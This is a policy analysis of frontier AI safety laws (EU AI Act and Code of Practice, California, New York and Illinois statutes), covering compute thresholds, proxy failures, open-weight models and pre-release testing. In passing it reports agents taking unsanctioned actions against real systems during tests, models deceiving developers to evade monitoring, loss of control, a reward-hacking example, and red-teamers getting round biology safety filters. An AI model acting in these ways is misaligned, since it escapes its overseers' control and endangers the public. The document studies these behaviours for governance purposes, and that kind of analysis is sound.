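# Can AI Laws Written Before AGI Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

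## What an AI law would have to do to prevent a catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The European Union and several American states have already passed laws aimed at today's most capable AI systems, partly to prevent disasters that these systems could help cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that experts disagree about how to define AGI, how to measure it and whether it can be built at all. A law that took effect only when AGI arrived would therefore lead to a dispute over whether it applied, and current frontier AI laws do not use the term as a trigger.

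They apply to models instead. A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts as it processes huge quantities of text, images or other data. Bommasani and colleagues use "foundation model" for one that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. The term "general-purpose AI model" in European law means roughly the same thing. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time, so a frontier model of one year may be unremarkable two years later.

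The strongest models at the end of 2026 work at or beyond expert level in much of mathematics and coding. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls the year's advances striking. Models have also found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

### The harms that frontier laws name

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 contains the most widely copied definition of catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, 2025). The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical,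 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, with no meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use a nearly identical definition, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a broader concept, systemic risk, which covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. One way for companies to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter (hosted online by the Future of Life Institute) names four such risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and the harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies that follow the Code must always assess all four, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University,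 explains.

The American definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. A thousand unconnected frauds of a few million dollars each would not meet it, even though they would do more than $1 billion of damage in total. The same is true of the slow decay of political institutions that worries Kolt, a legal scholar who wrote about catastrophic AI risk while the EU was still drafting its Act.

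One of the three dangers named on both sides of the Atlantic is that a model could give attackers expertise in weapons that they lack. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Those results don't prove that the models would help. Kolt cites a case in which a drug-discovery system, repurposed to design toxic molecules, produced designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. An attacker would still have to make the chemical, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how far such practical obstacles still hold attackers back.

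The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions on its own) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues did not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more.

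Loss of control, the least familiar of the three, means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. An agent misbehaving in a test is far less serious than one that nobody can ever switch off, but lawmakers now have evidence, as well as theory, about the early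 stages of the problem.

### The steps from a rule to a prevented harm

To prevent one of these harms, a law has to meet five conditions. It has to apply to the dangerous system. It has to require an action that lowers the danger, such as testing for weapons knowledge and withholding the model if the results are bad. Someone other than the developer has to be able to check that the developer complied. Someone also needs the power to stop the model if the check finds a serious problem. Finally, lawmakers or regulators have to update the rule as systems change, or it will still describe the systems that existed when they wrote it.

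*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008), a study of how British officials enforced environmental and fisheries rules, treats enforcement as five linked tasks. The 2007 working paper lists them as detecting bad behaviour, developing responses to it, applying those responses, assessing whether they worked, and modifying them. Weakness in one task weakens the others. For example, an agency that cannot detect violations cannot tell whether its penalties work, so it has no basis for changing them.

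Baldwin and Black also discuss a popular theory that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate gradually, through warnings and fines, to withdrawing a licence. They report the objection that this may not be feasible when the risk is potentially catastrophic, and that regulators may have to go straight to the more severe sanctions. A power to stop a frontier AI model is therefore of little use if an agency must first spend a year on persuasion and warnings.

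To prevent a catastrophe, an AI law would have to cover the dangerous model, require a test for the danger, give inspectors access to the results, let regulators block the release, and keep the test up to date. A hypothetical law might require developers of large models to test, before release, whether a model can coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If a model falls just below the legal size limit, the company can skip the test. If the law covers the model but demands only a published safety plan, the company can publish an excellent plan and release the model anyway. If the law demands the test but only the company sees the results, a hurried team can ask a few easy questions and record a pass. If inspectors see the results and find the danger, but their agency can only ask a court for a fine, the model can still go on sale days later. Even if the agency can block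 the release, a test that consists of written questions may later pass a new model that can operate laboratory equipment.

In each version, the rest of the law is sound, but it does not protect the public. If each of the five steps held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). In practice the steps are not independent, since a good inspector may notice that the size limit is in the wrong place, and a careful company may run a proper test that no law requires. The calculation only illustrates how a law can look strong clause by clause and still protect people badly.

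### No rule, a rule that misses, a rule nobody can enforce

A regulatory gap is a danger from an advanced system that no binding rule addresses, or that a rule names but nobody can check or stop. Gaps arise in different ways and need different remedies.

Sometimes there is no binding rule. The American executive order of 2026 on advanced AI creates a framework for the federal government to see frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the relevant section expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Binding duties are rare elsewhere too. Schwab and colleagues mapped the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the nineteen jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

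In other cases a rule exists, but its wording doesn't cover the system. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and so didn't account for newer machines. Lawmakers in California listed "loss of human control" among their concerns, yet frontier regulation only partly covers how companies use their own models internally, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Drafters can also word a law too broadly. Chesterman notes that the American computer-fraud statute of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse.

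The third possibility is a rule that covers the right system but can't be enforced. English fishing quotas in the early 2000s had clear legal force, but boats moved constantly, inspections at sea were expensive, and officials could check only a small share of catches. They relied on what fishermen reported, and Baldwin and Black describe extensive under-reporting. Regulators of frontier AI similarly depend on developers' own reports. They also need authority as well as expertise, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government AI evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

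If no rule exists, legislators have to pass one, and if a rule covers the wrong things, they have to redefine what it covers. If a rule can't be enforced, regulators need staff, access and legal powers, which a second rule on the same subject will not give them.

### Acting before harm, and acting on models

A duty to test a model before release applies before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit for damages comes afterwards. Lawmakers leave many ordinary accidents largely to the courts, because money goes some way towards repairing a broken leg or a burnt warehouse, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. Kolt gives several reasons not to rely on lawsuits where the harm would be catastrophic. Early action can be much cheaper than repair, and it keeps later policy choices open. Money also can't make up for some losses, such as those in Kolt's example of attackers who exploit a flaw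 in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure and cause a disaster on the scale of 9/11 or worse, followed by a war. A single company or insurer might be unable to pay even for the losses that money could cover. However, lawmakers who act early have to rely on thinner evidence.

Reporting duties fall between the two. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm that has already happened, so only the fourth gives the state a warning in time to prevent harm. That kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

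Laws also differ in what they regulate. A rule on uses governs what people do with AI, such as how a bank scores loan applicants. A rule on models or developers governs the technology itself and the company that trains it. Either kind can apply before or after harm occurs, but in practice rules on uses tend to apply late. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, but an inspector who examines one of those products may see no sign of them.

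There is still a serious case for rules on how AI is used. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, says that countries without a frontier developer have little influence over how foreign companies build models and would do better to govern how their own citizens deploy them. He may well be right about what those countries can achieve. But use rules offer little protection against the weapons danger, because the misuse may consist of one person's private conversations with a chatbot, with no bank, hospital or other supervised business involved.

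### Why existing safety law fits badly

Medicines, aircraft and consumer products already come under demanding safety law, but this law is hard to extend to frontier AI models because much of it starts from a known purpose. For example, regulators approve a drug for a stated condition, so they can ask whether it is safe and effective for that condition. A frontier model has no fixed use to test against, since the same model may draft contracts and search for software flaws.

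Hadfield (2026) identifies two more obstacles in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The first is scientific, since nobody can yet read a frontier model to find the cause of a failure. Programmers write an aircraft's autopilot software line by line, so investigators can trace a failure to the code, but frontier models aren't written that way. In Hadfield's example, a model was trained further on insecure computer code. It became good at producing such code, but it also began advising users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. A safety test confined to programming would have missed this. The second obstacle is secrecy. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science, but the leading AI companies keep their most advanced models and methods to themselves.

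An early draft of the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to apply a law built around specific uses to a general-purpose system. According to Kolt, the draft would have let the provider of such a system avoid the requirements for high-risk AI by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. Those instructions would not have stopped anyone who meant harm. The EU later added separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

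Older law is still useful. Chesterman thinks it would go too far to say that AI requires a complete overhaul of regulation, and he expects existing human rights and product liability law to handle problems such as bias and ordinary safety. The serious gap, in his view, is the lack of red lines for AI that people could not control or contain. There is also precedent for regulating a general-purpose technology directly. Hadfield points out that governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it. But a law that regulates AI models directly needs a way to identify the dangerous ones without reference to their use, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all started from the amount of computation used in training.

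## Which developers and models the laws reach

A company needs to know whether a safety law applies to it before it can test what its next model can do. Engineers planning a training run already know roughly how much arithmetic their computers will perform, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. The EU and the three American states set different FLOP cut-offs and attach different extra criteria.

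### The tests in each law

The EU's AI Act reserves its stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include any model with "high impact capabilities". Article 51 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities don't create a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

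The European Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), the training data and the amount of computation. Officials can therefore depart from the 10^25 FLOP threshold in either direction.

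California's SB 53 sets the compute threshold ten times higher and gives officials no such discretion. In the text on AGORA, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Planned computation counts too, so the law applies from the start of a large training run. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

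New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally covered models that required both 10^26 operations and computing costs above $100 million, and it defined a large developer by spending on computation. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

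| Law | Compute test | Extra test for the heavier duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (the provider can contest it), or designation by the Commission | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Disclosure statement January 2027; safety framework and audit January 2028 |

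Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine has the stronger case on who must comply, since the thresholds match, but the laws differ in their duties and dates. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, which few frontier developers would give up to avoid a reporting duty.

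The revenue test is meant to spare small companies. It measures how easily a company can pay for compliance, which isn't directly related to how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it training a model with well over 10^26 operations, and have no revenue. California would treat it as a frontier developer, so it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

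### A worked example

Engineers estimate the computation needed for training with a simple approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but it would be far too small to count as a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. With the same data, a model would need about 830 billion parameters to reach those states' threshold.

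In the same example, cutting the training data from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion would lower the total to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and might make the model only slightly worse. The Commission could still designate the model, but someone would first have to notice it and make the case for designating it.

Total parameter count can also mislead, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token would need about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 20 trillion tokens. That is less than half the European threshold, even though the model has ten times as many parameters as the one above.

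### What the count leaves out

The approximation covers the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The three state laws expressly add this later computation to the total. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that newer reinforcement learning methods produce large gains in ability for relatively little computation, so even a FLOP total that includes this later training is a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it used to be.

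A model can also become more capable after training if its operator gives it more time for each answer. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill with a 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason before replying. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computation to train. None of the four laws includes computation spent on running a model in its threshold.

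Developers can also stay below a law's threshold through distillation, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped that clause. California's law never explicitly covered distilled models, as JD Supra notes. The European guidelines partly address the problem by counting a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as a general-purpose model too. But that places it in the lower tier, where the duties on systemic risk don't apply.

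The state laws also leave out specialised models, because they apply only to foundation models. A model trained only on genetic sequences may greatly help someone design a pathogen, yet it falls outside the definition however large it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate, much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states did not copy that threshold.

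The falling cost of training also changes which models a fixed threshold covers. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. Some of the fall came from cheaper computers, which bring more and more ordinary models above the threshold, and some from better methods, which let developers build powerful models below it.

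### When a legal proxy stops tracking its purpose

The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure governance misspecification. It occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy, meaning a term or number that stands in for the rule's real purpose. The term comes from technical AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning, because points were easy to measure. It learned to drive in tight circles collecting bonuses, crashed repeatedly and never finished the course. Similarly, a company that keeps a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP complies with a rule without serving its purpose.

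The closest precedent is American export policy on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, so it restricted exports above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. As ordinary computers overtook it, officials raised it six times, to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link large numbers of cheap, unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine was no longer a good guide to the computing power a country could obtain. The government still kept the measure until 2006. Teams of small AI models may make a per-model threshold similarly uninformative.

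A badly chosen proxy can also make a law obsolete quickly. In 1992 Congress wrote a detailed royalty scheme for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become standard in American homes. The scheme's definition excluded music stored on computer hard drives, and the law was obsolete in less than six years. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the scheme did not apply to a device that copied music from a computer.

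These cases count against careless proxies, but the Institute for Law & AI doesn't conclude that lawmakers should stop using proxies. A 55 mph speed limit permits some dangerous driving and forbids some safe driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". Compute is similarly easy to apply because engineers can estimate it in advance and an outsider with access to the records can check the calculation.

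Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the obvious alternative, regulating any model that shows a dangerous ability, would reward companies for not looking, since a developer that never tested for weapons knowledge would never trigger the law. The EU's AI Act seems a sensible compromise. It uses compute to identify the obvious cases and lets regulators designate others, and its preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*) calls for adjusting the threshold as methods and hardware improve and for adding measures of capability. California has only part of this. An earlier version of its bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but the final law replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting by January 2027, which the legislature can ignore.

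### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that coverage depend mainly on the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. Companies' budgets also change more slowly than training methods, and legislators can understand them without technical training.

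Their better argument is that a law aimed at developers could address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so carelessly that a hostile government steals it. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own two models that are dangerous only when they work together, one that can act independently but knows little biology and a weaker one that knows a great deal about it. A rule based on the properties of individual models would not easily cover these dangers.

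A company-wide rule would also avoid disputes over when a slightly altered model becomes a new one. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities it had found in its systems, whatever it called those systems. Banks already face company-wide rules, since a failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI model that millions of people use looks more like the bank's product, because new attacks keep appearing and its developer keeps changing it.

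California's law is partly aimed at companies as a whole. Its revenue test applies to the company, and a safety framework must cover company matters such as cybersecurity and internal governance. But the law's duties are still tied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law encourages large developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it. The duties therefore don't cover models like o1-mini, even when their developer is already under supervision.

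Companies might try to escape a spending test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together. A sudden reorganisation would also be hard to hide because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A dangerous model from a small company is harder to deal with. Spending is also a proxy, and cheaper training makes it less reliable, just as it does a FLOP count. If many firms could build a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, a law limited to billion-dollar developers would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest that society would then need to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure resistant to attack. California's legislators acknowledged a similar problem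 in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

For now, the choice between the two designs matters less than the debate suggests, because both cover roughly the same few companies. The company-based approach looks better for covering a large firm's whole range of activities, while the EU's power of designation is the only tool in the four laws for singling out an unusually dangerous small model. A legislature could use both approaches.

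### Foreign developers and open-weight models

These laws can apply to foreign developers. New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company in Beijing that offers a large enough model to New Yorkers has the same duties as one in San Francisco. The EU likewise regulates models that providers place on its market, wherever the providers are based, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. But a foreign company can avoid the laws by staying out of these markets, and a state attorney general may find it very hard to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

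A developer that stays out of a market does little to protect the public there if its model can be downloaded. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them on private computers and train them further, including in ways that remove the model's safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other people soon built a family of models from them. Legal duties can therefore affect an open-weight model before its release but have very little effect afterwards.

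The state laws do not fill this gap by regulating the people who modify such models. A person becomes a frontier developer in California or New York only by using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 computing operations of their own. Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a few days of cheap computing does not meet this definition. Extending it to everyone who modifies a frontier model would cover thousands of students and small businesses, most of them harmless, and regulators still could not reach anonymous users.

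How much this matters depends on how good the freely available models are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Abiri puts the training cost at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although the full cost of development was probably much higher. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to danger, because a model can match another on general tests but do worse on questions about viruses. Still, even if a regulated developer finds a hazardous skill in its newest model and adds strong safeguards, a model with a similar skill and no effective safeguards may be free to download within a year.

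### China, the UK and other countries

China has binding AI rules, but they were written to address different dangers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures contain no compute threshold, and they exempt research and products that the Chinese public can't use. They give officials considerable control over what chatbots tell Chinese users about politics, but much less over what foreigners can do with published model weights. Abiri observes that when China loosens its AI rules, it mainly protects developers from new procedures and leaves existing content and security requirements in place.

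Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models. If China required developers to test models for weapons knowledge before publishing their weights, that could do more to keep published models from spreading such knowledge than another American state law.

The UK has relied on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked regulators such as those for medicines and finance to apply five general principles within their own fields, without a new statute. This covers AI use in hospitals and banks reasonably well, but no sector regulator is responsible for the general abilities of a frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests such models with their developers' cooperation, which no law requires.

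Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties are rare elsewhere, so a developer could move to many places to avoid frontier regulation. It might not gain much by moving, because it would still need customers, and the richest markets include the EU and the three American states. The lack of binding duties elsewhere matters most for developers that want to give a model away, since they don't need paying customers.

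### Whether domestic rules hand the lead to rivals

Because no country can bind every developer, politicians and companies often argue that a country that regulates its own will fall behind. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up safety rules to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that faster development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules noticeably slow developers, and that the lead brings more security than the rules would have.

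Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is good. On a ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and a rival that knows something is possible can often reproduce it more cheaply. The ranking figures end in early 2025 and cover only publicly available models, so they don't measure how far ahead unreleased models were.

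A short lead can be used to argue either for or against safety rules, though. Abiri takes it as a reason not to give up safety for speed, since the advantage would disappear within months. Someone who fears a Chinese victory could reply that a country only three months ahead would lose its lead under a rule that slowed it by four. Three months may also mean a large difference in ability when models improve this fast. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

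So the argument depends on how much delay a particular law causes, and critics of the existing state laws have a weak case on this point. California lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. It imposes no waiting period and requires no approval, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. This paperwork seems unlikely to delay a frontier developer by even a month. The competitive objection would be much more serious against a licensing system that held back each model for several months.

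Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, giving environmental standards and the rise of electric cars as an example. Much of the research behind this claim concerns pollution rules, and one review that Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That finding is reassuring about the cost of rules, but it is weak evidence that they would help AI companies innovate faster.

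The rapid spread of AI also creates a problem for Abiri's own side. If rivals can copy a dangerous ability within months, a domestic safety law protects the public from it only for those months, unless the rivals adopt similar rules. The delay is still useful because it lets software companies repair flaws before attackers have the tools to find them, and lets laboratories that sell synthetic DNA improve their screening of orders. For longer protection, the countries that produce the strongest models would have to agree on limits. The best-known attempt so far, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, binds its signatories only to meet again, by Abiri's count.

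## What developers must do before releasing a model

Before releasing a model large enough to come under these laws, a company must write several documents, and in Europe it must also run safety tests. The European rules are more demanding and begin with duties that apply to every general-purpose model, however harmless.

### Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of these basic duties. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such providers. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. A provider that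 releases its model under an open-source licence is exempt from both documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A company could meet all of these duties and still release a dangerous model. Article 53 makes it record its test results, but doesn't require a test for weapons knowledge or any other particular danger.

Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". CSET also lists duties to report serious incidents and to protect the model against intruders and thieves. Providers must notify the European Commission that they have such a model, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations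 under the AI Act*.

Article 55 doesn't state how small a risk has to be before a provider may release the model. On a literal reading, a provider that halved the chance of a disaster would have mitigated the risk, even if the remaining chance was far too high.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

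### How the Code of Practice works

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the general language of Article 55 into a procedure. It starts with a safety framework, a document in which the company explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

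The framework must include the company's limits on risk and the safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. The company must also include an estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. That estimate could give regulators some warning of a new danger before the model exists, which few other rules do.

For each model, the company must first identify the risks, including any beyond the four the Code names. It writes scenarios for how each harm could happen, then gathers evidence from sources such as expert interviews, records of past incidents and tests of the model itself. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can give the estimate as a range of numbers or a word such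 as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers of risk that it defines for each danger, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

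A company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Safeguards can include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company must also protect the model from theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download, because a thief would then gain little by stealing this one.

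Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. In it, the company must justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. The report must also contain all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples give officials a chance to notice if the questions were easy, which they couldn't tell from a score alone.

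### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so a company that refuses to sign must still assess its models. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, although this is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, and the Commission assesses whether those means are good enough.

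The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and many of the signatories are small, so it affects fewer than 21 companies.

Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, is on the list. Meta and DeepSeek have both released strong open-weight models, for which checks before release matter most.

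### A dangerous model in Europe

A hypothetical San Francisco company with $4 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for the laws of the EU and all three states to apply. The company has also signed the Code.

Heron is good at biology. To measure how good, the company runs a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Volunteers with no laboratory training answer questions about producing a dangerous virus. Those who use only the web get 25% right, and those who also use Heron get 60% right, an uplift of 35 percentage points.

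The company's framework has a lower tier for models that raise novices' scores by more than 10 points and an upper tier for those that raise them by more than 40. Heron is in the lower tier. Under the framework, the company may release a lower-tier model only with safeguards that reduce the increase to 10 points or less.

The company adds filters, and scores fall to 30%, only 5 points above the web group, so Heron seems to pass. But testers who spend two days attacking the filters get the volunteers' scores back up to 50%. The company can't rely on the 30% figure, because the safety margin has to allow for safeguards that people can get around. It builds better filters, gives the full biology features only to vetted researchers, and repeats the test. This time, volunteers with the testers' help reach 32%, or 7 points above the web group. The company decides that the risk is acceptable.

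In its model report, the company must now show Heron's results with and without the safeguards, describe how testers attacked the filters, and explain why a 7-point increase is tolerable. It should also state what would change its mind, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the filters. The company chose the 10-point limit, ran the test and made the decision itself. Officials at the AI Office can read the report and ask for more samples, but the company can start selling Heron without their approval and without waiting for a reply.

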